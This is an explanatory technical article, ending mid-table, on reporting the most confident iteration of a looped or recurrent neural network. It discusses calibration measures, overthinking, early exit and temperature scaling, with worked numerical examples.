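# Choosing which iteration of a neural network to report by its own confidence

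## Networks that give an answer after every step

Most neural networks pass an input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the last layer produces the answer. An iterative network repeatedly updates an internal state with the same block of layers, for as many steps as the user chooses. The state keeps the same shape throughout, so the layer that converts it into an answer works after any step. Ten steps therefore produce ten answers to the same problem, which may differ.

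When a network gives an answer after every step, the user has to decide which one to report. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on mazes, chess puzzles and strings of bits. They used the highest-confidence rule, reporting the answer from the step at which the network's own probabilities were highest.

### State, update and readout

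Let x be the input and h(t) the internal state after t steps. The network then consists of three functions:

h(0) = P(x)

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

p(t) = G(h(t))

P converts the input into an initial state. F, the update, is the block of layers that the network applies at every step with the same weights. G, the readout, converts the state into a list of probabilities p(t), one for each possible answer, which add up to one. The network's answer at step t is the option with the largest probability. If the output has many parts, such as the pixels of a maze, the readout gives a separate list for each part.

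The update takes x as well as h(t) because many designs feed the problem back in at every step. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this feature recall, and added it so that a long run cannot erase the problem from the state. Other designs supply the input only once. One is the language model that Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, built to choose among options listed by the caller: each loop receives only the state that the previous loop produced. ("Loop" is the usual word for a step in language models of this kind.)

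These networks are built to give an answer after every step, but training determines whether the early answers are useful. Gan and colleagues trained SanSi with eight loops and penalised errors at all of them. After one loop, it answered 58.4% of the test questions correctly. When they penalised errors only at the eighth loop, accuracy after one loop was 35.6%, although accuracy after the eighth fell by only about one point.

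### Why the number of steps stays open

Training uses a fixed number of steps or a number drawn from a range. The equations allow the user to run the network for a different number of steps afterwards, and harder problems can require more than were used in training.

In the prefix-sum task, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones up to that position. The last output bit therefore depends on every input bit. In the recall networks of Bansal and colleagues, each layer combines a position only with its immediate neighbours, and each step has five layers, so information travels at most five positions per step, or 150 in 30 steps. In a 512-bit string, the first bit cannot influence the last output bit until the network has run for more than 100 steps, whatever its weights. Bansal and colleagues trained on 32-bit strings with at most 30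 steps, and their best networks solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps.

Gan and colleagues found the same pattern in language. In their "liar chains", each person says that another lies or tells the truth, and the question is whether the last person tells the truth. They trained SanSi on chains of up to eight steps, and counted a length as solved if accuracy was at least 75% at that length and every shorter one. One loop was enough for length three, two loops for length six and four loops for length eleven.

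Extra steps can also make the network lose correct answers it had already reached. On the main SanSi test of 10,027 questions, accuracy fell from 72.0% at loop 8, the last one trained, to 70.1% at loop 16. Stopping too early misses answers that the network could have reached. The right number of steps varies by problem, and the user does not know it in advance.

### Confidence in one output and in many

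For a problem with a single output, the confidence at step t is the probability of the top answer:

c(t) = the largest of the probabilities in p(t)

In one SanSi test item, the premises are that no road is dustless and that some streets are roads, and the task is to label the statement "Some streets are dustless" as true, false or unknown. After one loop, the model's answer was "true", with confidence 0.83. After eight loops, it was "unknown", which is correct, with confidence 0.97.

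Software vendors also use "confidence" for other quantities. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose among listed options, Brom and Weigang (2026) found three quantities in use: the top probability, the top probability rescaled to run from zero to one, and a measure based on entropy, which reflects how evenly the probabilities are spread over all the options. When the number of options is fixed, the first two always rank answers the same way. With three or more options, the entropy measure can reverse that ranking. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have a lower top value than 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, but they are less spread out, so they score higher on the entropy measure.

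An output with many parts has a top probability at every position, and someone has to choose how to combine them. The candidates are the mean, the minimum and the product. Suppose that a maze has 100 pixels, each either on or off the path, and that the network gives these two outputs at different steps:

| Top probabilities | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pixels at 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
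| 98 pixels at 1.00, two at 0.55 | 0.991 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The mean is higher for the second output, while the minimum and the product are higher for the first. The rankings differ because the three scores measure different things. If the probabilities are accurate, the mean is the expected share of correct pixels. If errors at different pixels are also independent, the product is the chance that the whole maze is correct. The minimum is an upper limit on that chance, whether or not the errors are independent.

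The mean is the usual choice, and "confidence" without qualification refers to it. It does not quite match how researchers score these problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged confidence over pixels but counted a maze as solved only if every pixel was right. In *C-voting*, Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026) average over the blank cells of a Sudoku but likewise score whole boards. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the average as a good proxy.

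### Calibration and ranking

A network is calibrated if, for every confidence level c, a fraction c of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. For example, nine out of ten answers given with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. Brom and Weigang stress that calibration is a property of groups of answers and implies nothing about any single answer.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of answers in the bin. In the notation of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), slightly simplified:

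ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | acc_b − conf_b |, summed over the bins b

A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

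In an example with ten answers, six are right. Five of the ten have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.7, and two of those are right.

Accuracy in the first group is 0.8, which is 0.1 below the stated confidence of 0.9. In the second group it is 0.4, which is 0.3 below the stated confidence of 0.7. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

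To compute the AUROC, pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The four right answers at 0.9 have higher confidence than the three wrong ones at 0.7, and these 12 pairs count as 1 each. Ten pairs are ties (four at 0.9 and six at 0.7) and count as one half each. In the remaining two pairs the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so they count as 0. The AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

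Now keep the answers and change only the confidences:

| First five answers | Second five answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, calibration becomes perfect and the ranking stays the same. In the third row, every answer has confidence 0.6 and six in ten are right, so calibration is again perfect, but the confidences no longer indicate which answers to trust. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) calls this a key limitation of ECE.

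Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement of ECE. Brom and Weigang warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high when bins hold few answers. They use fifteen bins and Gan and colleagues use ten, so a small difference between their ECE values could come from the binning alone.

### Right answers found and lost

The table below shows four problems over five steps.

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
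|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Always reporting the last step gives a score of 50%. The best single step to use for all problems is step 3, which gives 75%. Picking the best step for each problem gives 100%, because every problem's row contains a right answer.

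That last figure is the oracle accuracy, the share of problems with a right answer at one or more of the steps. It is an upper limit for any rule that picks a step. Nobody can obtain it in practice, because picking the right step for each problem requires knowing the solution. Finding the best fixed step also requires solutions, but only for a set of practice problems. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) used oracle accuracy to separate failures to pick a right answer from failures to produce one. They trained small looped networks to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tested them on 20 to 60 digits. For networks trained with 20 steps, oracle accuracy on the longer sums was 34.2%, and accuracy at the prescribed twentieth step was 16.4 points lower. Better selection could have recovered at most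 those 16.4 points, because on about two thirds of the sums no step gave a right answer.

Problems B and C in the table are cases of overthinking, in which the network reaches a right answer and then loses it by running more steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted a maze for which the output matched the solution for two steps before a few pixels flipped. In one SanSi item, the task is to judge whether a sentence about Europe being fully forested by 9000 BP answers a question about when that happened. The probability of the correct reply, "yes", fell from 0.98 after one loop to 0.11 after eight. Overall, 11.7% of SanSi's test items were answered correctly at some loop but incorrectly at the eighth. The share of items lost this way equals oracle accuracy minus last-step accuracy. In the table, it is 50 points.

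The term "overthinking" was in use before it was applied to iterative networks, and it originally had a broader meaning. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) studied image classifiers whose layers all have separate weights, and added readouts at six points along the stack. They defined a network as overthinking whenever it reaches the right answer before the last layer, even if it keeps that answer. They called the effect wasteful when the later layers only used extra computation, and destructive when they turned a right answer into a wrong one.

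### Choosing an output and saving computation

The wasteful and destructive effects need different remedies. Kaya and colleagues calculated that if the right answers were known in advance, stopping one classifier at its first right answer would cut average computation by 43% and raise accuracy from 59% to 75%. Computation would fall because later layers would not run, and accuracy would rise because those layers would have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

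The highest-confidence rule selects an output only after the run is complete. The user sets a number of steps T, runs them all, computes c(1) to c(T) and reports the output of the step with the largest value. Every problem therefore takes T steps. Saving computation requires choosing at each step whether to continue, without knowing the results of later steps. The simplest way to do this is the threshold rule, which stops at the first step whose confidence reaches a set value. Some models instead have an exit gate, a small trained layer that outputs the probability of stopping at each step.

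On problem A in the table, a good stopping rule saves four of the five steps, while a rule for choosing an output can't improve the answer. On problem D, any early stop misses the only right answer, but a rule that chooses among the outputs of all five steps can still find it.

Reports of "early exit" sometimes fail to distinguish stopping computation early from selecting an earlier prediction. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Looped Transformers*, point out that selecting an earlier prediction saves no computation if the later steps have already run. Their example is the released code of Ouro, the looped language model on which SanSi builds. Its exit threshold determines which loop's output the user receives, but the model still runs every loop.

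In practice, stopping early can also save less computation than the step count suggests. Gan and colleagues could skip 44% of SanSi's loops with no change in accuracy when each question ran only the loops it needed. The saving fell to about 25% in fixed batches, where finished questions have to wait for the slowest one.

Progress on one task need not bring progress on the other. For language models that write out their reasoning, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes computation, from harmful overthinking, which loses a right answer. Reducing verbose overthinking did not reduce the harmful kind.

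## Keeping the most confident output: the rule and its first experiments

The highest-confidence rule takes only a few lines of code. P creates the internal state from the problem x, F updates it and G reads it. For a run of T steps, the procedure is:

```
h = P(x)
best_confidence = 0
for t = 1 to T:
    h = F(h, x)
    p = G(h)
    c = average over positions of the largest probability in p
    if c > best_confidence:
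        best_confidence = c
        best_output = the most probable option at each position
report best_output
```

The program stores only one output and its confidence per problem, however large T is. When it runs problems in a batch, it compares confidence separately for each one, so two mazes in the same batch can get their answers from different steps.

The rule requires a readout after each of the T steps, whereas always reporting the last step requires only one. The extra computation can be small. In the prefix-sum networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the repeated block has four layers, each producing 120 numbers per position, and the readout has three layers, which produce 60, 30 and 2. One readout takes about 16% as many multiplications as one step, so a 16-step run takes about 15% more multiplications under the rule than with a single readout.

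Rounding can affect which step is chosen. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within a few hundred-millionths of 1 rounds to exactly 1. If several steps have probabilities that round to 1 at every position, they tie, and the code above keeps the earliest. Comparing the total probability of the other options avoids most of these ties, because computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1.

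### How the answer depends on the length of the run

The table below shows eight steps of a run on one invented maze. The last two columns show what the rule would report if the run ended at each step.

| Step | Confidence | Answer at this step | Step chosen | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | wrong | 1 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.71 | wrong | 2 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.84 | wrong | 3 | wrong |
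| 4 | 0.93 | right | 4 | right |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 4 | right |
| 6 | 0.88 | wrong | 4 | right |
| 7 | 0.95 | wrong | 7 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.90 | wrong | 7 | wrong |

A run of six steps ends on a wrong answer, but the rule reports the right one from step 4. With a seventh step, the rule reports the wrong answer from step 7 because that answer has a confidence of 0.95. Only a later output with confidence above 0.95 can replace it.

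The highest confidence so far can never fall. A longer run therefore either leaves the reported answer alone or replaces it with a later, more confident one. For a set of problems, let A(T) be the share for which the rule reports a right answer after T steps. Then:

A(T+1) − A(T) = gains − losses

When step T+1 sets a new highest confidence on a problem, the problem counts as a gain if a right answer replaces a wrong one, and as a loss if a wrong answer replaces a right one. The same equation holds if the user always reports the last step, but then every change of answer counts, whatever its confidence. The rule therefore keeps a right answer unless a later step gives a different answer with higher confidence.

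The user no longer has to choose a step but still has to choose T, and the example shows that a larger T is not always safer. When evaluating rules that use confidence to decide when to stop, Le and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum number of steps, how often the program checks the rule and how much computation the checks add. These details also matter when evaluating a rule that keeps the most confident output.

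### The 2021 experiments

Researchers had used confidence to judge intermediate answers before 2021. Kaya and colleagues applied the threshold rule to their image classifiers and found that it worked less well on images where the readouts disagreed. Disagreement lowered the confidence of the right answers, so these images often went through the network without taking an early exit. The highest-confidence rule has no threshold, so it can choose a right answer with a confidence of 0.6 if every other step has less.

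Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced the rule as part of their method for scoring networks. They mainly wanted to know whether a network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for more steps. They used residual networks, in which each small group of layers adds its result to its input. The iterative version repeats the same four-layer block. They compared it with feed-forward networks, which have the same layout but separate weights for each block. With one layer at the input and three in the readout, a ten-step network has 44 layers.

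| Task | Training problems | Harder test problems | Steps in training | Steps in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32-bit strings | 40-bit and 44-bit strings | 10 | 10 to 16 |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | 20 | 20 to 27 |
| Chess puzzles | rated below 1,385 | rated above 1,385 | 20 | 20 to 24 |

Each prefix-sum set held 10,000 random strings. The maze sets held 50,000 small mazes for training and 10,000 larger ones for testing. The chess puzzles, 600,000 for training and 100,000 for testing, came from Lichess, an open-source chess server. Lichess rates puzzles much as it rates players, counting each attempt as a game between player and puzzle, so puzzles that strong players fail get high ratings.

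The metric on all three tasks was exact match, meaning the whole answer had to be right. In chess, the network scored each of the 64 squares, and the two highest-scoring squares had to be the origin and destination of the best move.

On prefix sums, iterative networks trained and tested with ten steps solved 31.0% of the 40-bit strings, against 24.8% for feed-forward networks of the same depth. When Schwarzschild and colleagues ran ten-step networks for more steps, accuracy on the harder strings rose above 90%. They also tried feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers, but the best result was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings.

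The gain depends partly on how far information can travel. In these networks, it travels four positions per step, plus a total of four more through the input layer and the readout. The first bit of a 40-bit string therefore cannot influence the last output bit before step 9, or before step 10 for a 44-bit string. But information can travel as far in a 68-layer feed-forward network as in a 16-step iterative one, and the feed-forward network was far less accurate, so distance alone does not explain the gain.

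On the larger mazes, accuracy was about half after the 20 steps used in training and above 70% after five more. Extra steps helped much less in chess, where accuracy on the harder puzzles stayed between about 74% and 75% from step 20 to step 24. On four sets of still harder puzzles, accuracy ranged from about 61% down to about 46%, and extra steps changed it by a point or less on each set. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a puzzle's rating may be a poor measure of how much computation it needs. If so, there is less reason to expect extra steps to help on highly rated puzzles.

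### What average confidence measures on each task

For prefix sums, Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted the outputs of a ten-step network on a 40-bit string over 11 steps. The early bits settled first, and the last ones settled only at the final step. As a simplification, suppose that each settled bit has a top probability of 1 and each unsettled bit has 0.5. With k settled bits, the average confidence is:

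c = (k + 0.5 × (40 − k)) / 40 = 0.5 + k/80

Each newly settled bit adds 1/80 to the confidence, so the most confident step is the one with the most settled bits. If the bits settle on the right values, the rule reports the most complete answer.

The rule's effect on mazes is less clear. On the plotted maze, a network trained with six steps showed two routes leaving one end at step 4, reached the right answer at steps 7 and 8, and then lost it. The rule gives the right answer only if step 7 or step 8 has a higher average confidence than every wrong step. The plot shows the probability of each pixel but not the average, so we can't tell from it whether the rule would choose a correct step.

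The average is even less sensitive to one uncertain pixel because each image has 1,024 pixels (32 × 32, including padding). If one pixel's top probability drops from 1 to 0.5, the average falls by only about 0.0005.

Chess shows a different problem. In a plotted example, the network gave every square the same score after one step, and its output looked much the same until step 14. At step 15 it gave weight to several rook moves and one queen move. Over the next five steps it settled on the rook and then on its destination.

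Schwarzschild and colleagues describe averaging confidence over pixels for mazes and give no separate formula for chess. The same average would work poorly for chess, because only two of the 64 squares belong to the move. A network that had learned only this fact would give every square a probability of 2/64, or 0.031, of belonging to the move. Its top option on every square would be "not part of the move", with probability 0.969, so its average confidence would also be 0.969.

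Now suppose that the network has narrowed the choice to two equally likely moves with no square in common. Four squares have a top probability of 0.5 and the other 60 have 1:

c = (60 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 64 = 0.969

The two averages are exactly equal, although the second output contains far more information about the puzzle. Averaging only over the two chosen squares, using the probability that each belongs to the move, instead gives 0.031 for the first output and 0.5 for the second. When outputs are mostly background, the choice of positions to average can matter as much as the rule.

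### The missing comparisons

Schwarzschild and colleagues justify the rule in one sentence, saying that confidence is "a good surrogate for correctness" on all three tasks. They report no calibration error or AUROC to support this. They also don't report the accuracy of using the last step or the best fixed step.

Their results therefore measure the network and the rule together. The rise from about half to above 70% on mazes shows that longer runs help when the rule selects the output, but not how much of the rise came from better outputs and how much from better selection. Always reporting the last step might have done nearly as well, or better.

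The missing comparison also affects the results against feed-forward networks, which have one output, whereas the iterative networks used the most confident of several. This advantage is probably small for 40-bit strings and ten steps, because only steps 9 and 10 can use the whole string. In a 16-step run, eight steps can, so selection could matter more.

In later work, Kubo and colleagues use average confidence to choose among separate runs started from different random states, and Gan and colleagues found in SanSi that confidence keeps rising after the answer has settled, even when the answer is wrong.

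### Why the accuracy curves can hide decay

Schwarzschild and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of test steps. The natural reading of their rule is that, at each point T, it selects from all steps up to T, as in the pseudocode above. On this reading, each point shows the accuracy of the outputs with the highest confidence so far (a running maximum), and the output of step T itself may be much less accurate.

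The difference can be large. Suppose a network has solved 80 of 100 problems by step 10 but loses 70 of those answers by step 20, and its wrong answers always have lower confidence than its right ones.

| Steps run | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the last step | 40% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the highest-confidence rule | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Under that assumption, the rule's accuracy equals the oracle accuracy for the steps run so far, which can never fall. Someone who saw only the second row could easily conclude that the network was stable.

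A flat curve could therefore mean either that the outputs stay right or that they go wrong with less confidence. If the rule chooses among all steps so far, accuracy can fall only when a later wrong answer has higher confidence than an earlier right one. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw accuracy fall by a few tenths of a point when they ran extra steps on new problems of the size used in training. If their rule did include all earlier steps, confidence picked the wrong step in at least a few of those cases.

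Their curves also end only four to eight steps after the number used in training, so decay has little chance to appear under any rule.

Plotting last-step accuracy beside the rule's accuracy would show whether a network decays. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) released the original code in *easy to hard*, but stopped maintaining it in February 2022. Its replacement, documented in *deep thinking* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2022), can run the same experiments. The user sets the range of test steps, and the program saves the accuracy at each step. Users can also add their own test method, such as one that scores both the last output and the most confident output. Trained networks are available for all three tasks, but unlike the 2021 networks, they use input recall and a later training method.

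### The rule one year later

Bansal and colleagues, five of whom had worked on the 2021 experiments, tested much longer runs. They kept the rule for the older design, which lacks recall, to make the comparison with their new networks fair. For the new networks, they instead used the output of the last step. They write in a footnote that the rule "marginally mitigates overthinking" on the problem sizes of 2021, but they do not report the size of the benefit.

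The chess results are the strongest evidence against the rule from this period. Bansal and colleagues trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and tested on the next 100,000. The older design reached its best accuracy, 78.8%, after 32 steps. Accuracy fell substantially after about 70 steps, even though the rule was in use and was supposed to keep right answers as the run continued. If the rule compared all the steps up to each point, later wrong answers must have had higher confidence than earlier right ones on many puzzles.

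On much larger problems, the rule made no visible difference. The older design solved none of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59 × 59 mazes. We can't tell from a score of zero whether the network never produced a right answer or the rule never selected one. Right answers were probably rare or absent, judging by a closely related network that also lacked recall but was trained with the new method. Its best accuracy on 512-bit strings was 11.3%, with the last step's output reported.

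Bansal and colleagues improved the network instead of the selection rule. With recall and the new training method, they got their 97% on 512-bit strings using only the last output, which did equally well on the 59 × 59 mazes. On chess, accuracy peaked at 82.7% after 57 steps and did not decline as the run continued.

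## When the most confident step is a correct one

The highest-confidence rule compares a network's outputs on one problem with each other, never with its outputs on other problems. Leaving ties aside, it reports a right answer exactly when

highest confidence at any right step > highest confidence at any wrong step

Choosing a step by its confidence can affect whether the reported answer is right only on mixed problems, where some steps are right and others are wrong.

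The usual measures of confidence do not isolate these problems. ECE compares confidence with accuracy over groups of answers, and AUROC compares the confidence of right and wrong answers from anywhere in the test set. Both can look good because the network is more confident on easy problems than on hard ones, which does not help choose among the steps of a single problem.

### Ranking the steps of one problem

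Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the difference between ranking responses across questions and within one question. Their example has two questions with ten responses each. On one question, nine responses are right and all ten have a score of 1. On the other, one response is right and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question, because the ten scores are equal. If the responses to one question were steps of an iterative network, their scores would give no basis for choosing among them.

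Computing the AUROC for each mixed problem and then averaging fixes this. Zhou and colleagues did so for five language models on competition mathematics and science questions, using responses that each model had generated separately. For every model, all four certainty scores they tried distinguished between questions better than between right and wrong responses to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the scores performed close to chance within questions.

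A similar gap can appear when judgments follow one another, as steps of one run do and separate responses do not. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested models that assess their own progress during a task. Across all tasks, the AUROC was above chance for all eight models, ranging from 53% to 93%. Within single executions, most models could still partly rank their judgments, but Gemini was close to chance.

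A well-calibrated confidence can still rank responses poorly. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting a confidence from a language model, and used each to weight votes among several responses to a question. The best-calibrated method, which asked the model to rate its response as 0 or 1, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005. But when it compared a right and a wrong response to the same question, it ranked the right one higher only 52% of the time. A method that used the model's probability of giving the rating 1 had an ECE of 0.030 and ranked 62% of the pairs correctly. An unweighted vote needed about 11 responses to match a ten-response vote weighted by the 0-or-1 ratings, and about 19 to match one weighted by the probabilities.

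The most direct measure of how well the rule chooses is the share of mixed problems on which the most confident step is right, because the rule uses only the top of the ranking. Even the within-problem AUROC can be misleading, since it depends on the whole ranking. Take a problem with five right steps and five wrong ones. If one wrong step has the highest confidence and the other four have the lowest, the rule reports a wrong answer even though the AUROC is 0.8. If one right step comes first, followed by the five wrong steps and then the other four right ones, the rule reports a right answer even though the AUROC is only 0.2.

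### A condition that makes the rule optimal

There is a condition under which no other rule based on confidences can do better. Write C for the whole list of confidences on a problem, c(1) to c(T). Suppose that at every step t

P(the answer at step t is right, given C) = c(t)

This condition requires that, among all problems with the same list C, step t answers a fraction c(t) correctly. It is stronger than ordinary calibration, which requires only that a fraction c(t) of all answers with confidence c(t) are correct.

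The proof is short. Let a rule look at C and choose step s(C). Among problems with this list, it is right with probability c(s(C)), which cannot exceed the largest value in the list. Averaging over all problems, written E, gives

accuracy of the rule = E[c(s(C))] ≤ E[max c(t)]

The highest-confidence rule always chooses the largest value, so its accuracy equals the upper limit. Choosing a step at random cannot beat it, since the average of several values is never above the largest.

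Suppose that on half the problems the confidence is 0.9 at step 1 and 0.6 at step 2, and on the rest it is 0.5 at step 1 and 0.8 at step 2. If the condition holds, always reporting step 1 gives an accuracy of 70%, and so does always reporting step 2. Reporting the more confident step on each problem gives 85%. Under this condition, the rule never does worse than the best fixed step, because always choosing that step is one of the rules in the comparison.

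The result covers only rules that use confidences alone. A rule that also compares the answers could do better, for example by using the fact that eight of ten steps agree. Disagreement can also show that the condition fails. Suppose two steps have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and give different answers on every problem with this list of confidences. At most one answer to each problem can be right, so the two steps' chances of being correct add up to at most 1, but their confidences add up to 1.7.

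The rule can also be optimal when the confidences are not accurate probabilities. It is optimal if the true chance of being right is an increasing function of confidence and this function is the same at every step of a problem. The most confident step then still has the best chance of being right, and the proof holds with the true chances in place of the confidences.

In an extreme case, a network's confidence is 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong. Choosing the most confident iteration then gives a right answer on every problem where one exists, so it reaches the oracle accuracy. But if 60% of the answers are right, the average confidence is 0.974. With ten or fifteen equal bins, all the answers fall in the top bin and the ECE is 0.374. The largest ECE among the 19 uncorrected networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* was 0.165.

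### Calibrated steps that mislead the rule

Calibration at each step separately does not give the stronger condition. In the following example, two groups of problems are equally common:

| Problems | Step 1: confidence | Step 1: accuracy | Step 2: confidence | Step 2: accuracy | Rule chooses | Rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 90% | 0.7 | 100% | step 1 | 90% |
| Group B | 0.5 | 50% | 0.7 | 40% | step 2 | 40% |
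| All | 0.7 on average | 70% | 0.7 | 70% | | 65% |

Both steps are perfectly calibrated. Step 1 is right on 90% of the problems where its confidence is 0.9 and on 50% where it is 0.5. Step 2 always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 70% of problems. Yet choosing the more confident step for each problem scores 65%, five points below either step alone, while choosing the less confident step would score 75%.

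The standard measures would not reveal the problem. The ECE is zero, whether computed for each step or for both together, and the AUROC over all the answers is 0.68. The reported answers have an average confidence of 0.8, but their accuracy is 65%.

The rule fails because the confidence at step 1 contains information about the answer at step 2. The answer at step 2 is always right when the confidence at step 1 is 0.9, but only 40% of the time when it is 0.5. The confidence at step 2 is the same in both groups, so it averages over this difference.

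Information can also flow the other way, when a later step shows that an earlier confident answer was doubtful. Suppose that a network answers 100 yes-or-no problems. At step 1 it answers "yes" to all of them with confidence 0.9, and 90 of these answers are right. At step 2 it has taken in more of the input:

| Answer at step 2 | Problems | Confidence at step 2 | Right at step 1 | Right at step 2 | Rule chooses |
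|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| still "yes" | 85 | 0.988 | 84 | 84 | step 2 |
| changed to "no" | 15 | 0.6 | 6 | 9 | step 1 |

Both steps are again calibrated. Always reporting step 2 gives 93 right answers, while the rule gives 90. On the 15 problems where the answer changed, the rule reports the step 1 answer, because the network was more confident before it had the extra information. The rule can therefore do worse than reporting the last step when an iterative network corrects itself cautiously.

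### Errors in confidence, sorted by their effect

Whether a calibration error matters depends on how it differs between steps. The table below shows one problem with three steps, with different errors added to the true chances of being right.

| Error | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true chances) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | step 2 |
| Same shift at every step | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | step 2 |
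| Overconfidence that grows with the step | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 | step 3 |
| Overconfident early readout | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | step 1 |

If the confidence at every step is too high by 0.10, the same step is still chosen, although the confidence reported for its answer is 0.10 too high. The same error would make the threshold rule stop too soon.

If a network's overconfidence grows with each step, the rule tends to choose a step near the end of the run. It then behaves much like reporting the last step and gives little protection against overthinking. SanSi may have this problem, since Gan and colleagues found that its calibration improved only up to the third of eight loops.

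Overconfident early readouts, by contrast, can stop the rule from reporting a later, better answer. Running the network for more steps then helps only if the confidence eventually rises above the early value. The overconfidence may come from the averaging rather than from the network. As the chess example showed, an average over 64 squares can start at 0.969 before the network has learned anything about the puzzle.

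Random errors cause a different problem, because the most confident step tends to be one whose confidence is too high. Suppose every step has a 0.70 chance of being correct, and its confidence is 0.70 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average confidence of the chosen step is about 0.78 after 10 steps and 0.83 after 100, although the accuracy is 70% in both cases. Neighbouring steps usually have similar errors, so the inflation should be smaller in a real network, but the confidence of the reported answer still needs its own calibration check.

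Noise can also change which step the rule chooses. If two steps have a 0.72 and a 0.70 chance of being correct, errors of this size make the rule choose the worse one about 39% of the time, which lowers overall accuracy by less than one point. With chances of 0.80 and 0.60, it almost never chooses the worse one. Long runs are riskier. If one step has a chance of 0.80 and 100 others have 0.70, one of the 100 will have the highest confidence more often than not.

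### Temperature scaling

The standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling. The last layer of a network produces a score for each option, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature τ. For probabilities p_1 to p_K, the result is

new p_k = p_k^(1/τ) / (p_1^(1/τ) + ... + p_K^(1/τ))

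A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes the most probable option, so the answer at each step stays the same.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made it a common correction for neural networks in 2017. In one of that paper's examples, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. More flexible corrections often did worse because they have more numbers to fit. Matrix scaling, which mixes all the logits, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5%.

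The 2017 work also offered an explanation for the overconfidence. Training minimises the negative log of the probability the network gives the right answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

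Fitting the temperature means choosing the value that minimises the same loss on labelled problems the network did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best value if the network gets at least one of these problems wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and all confidences go to 1.

This could easily happen with an iterative network. Suppose someone fits a separate temperature for each step, and step 20 solves all of a small set of practice mazes. Step 20's confidence would then become 1 on every new maze, and no other step could exceed it. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at or above 1, so that the correction can never make the network more confident.

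A single temperature shared by all steps would not change the rule's choice if it always kept the steps in order. For one yes-or-no output, it does. The new top probability is an increasing function of the old one, so the most confident step stays the most confident. With three or more options, the order can change:

| Probabilities | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: (0.692, 0.308, 0) | 0.692 | 0.600 |
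| Step 2: (0.792, 0.104, 0.104) | 0.792 | 0.580 |

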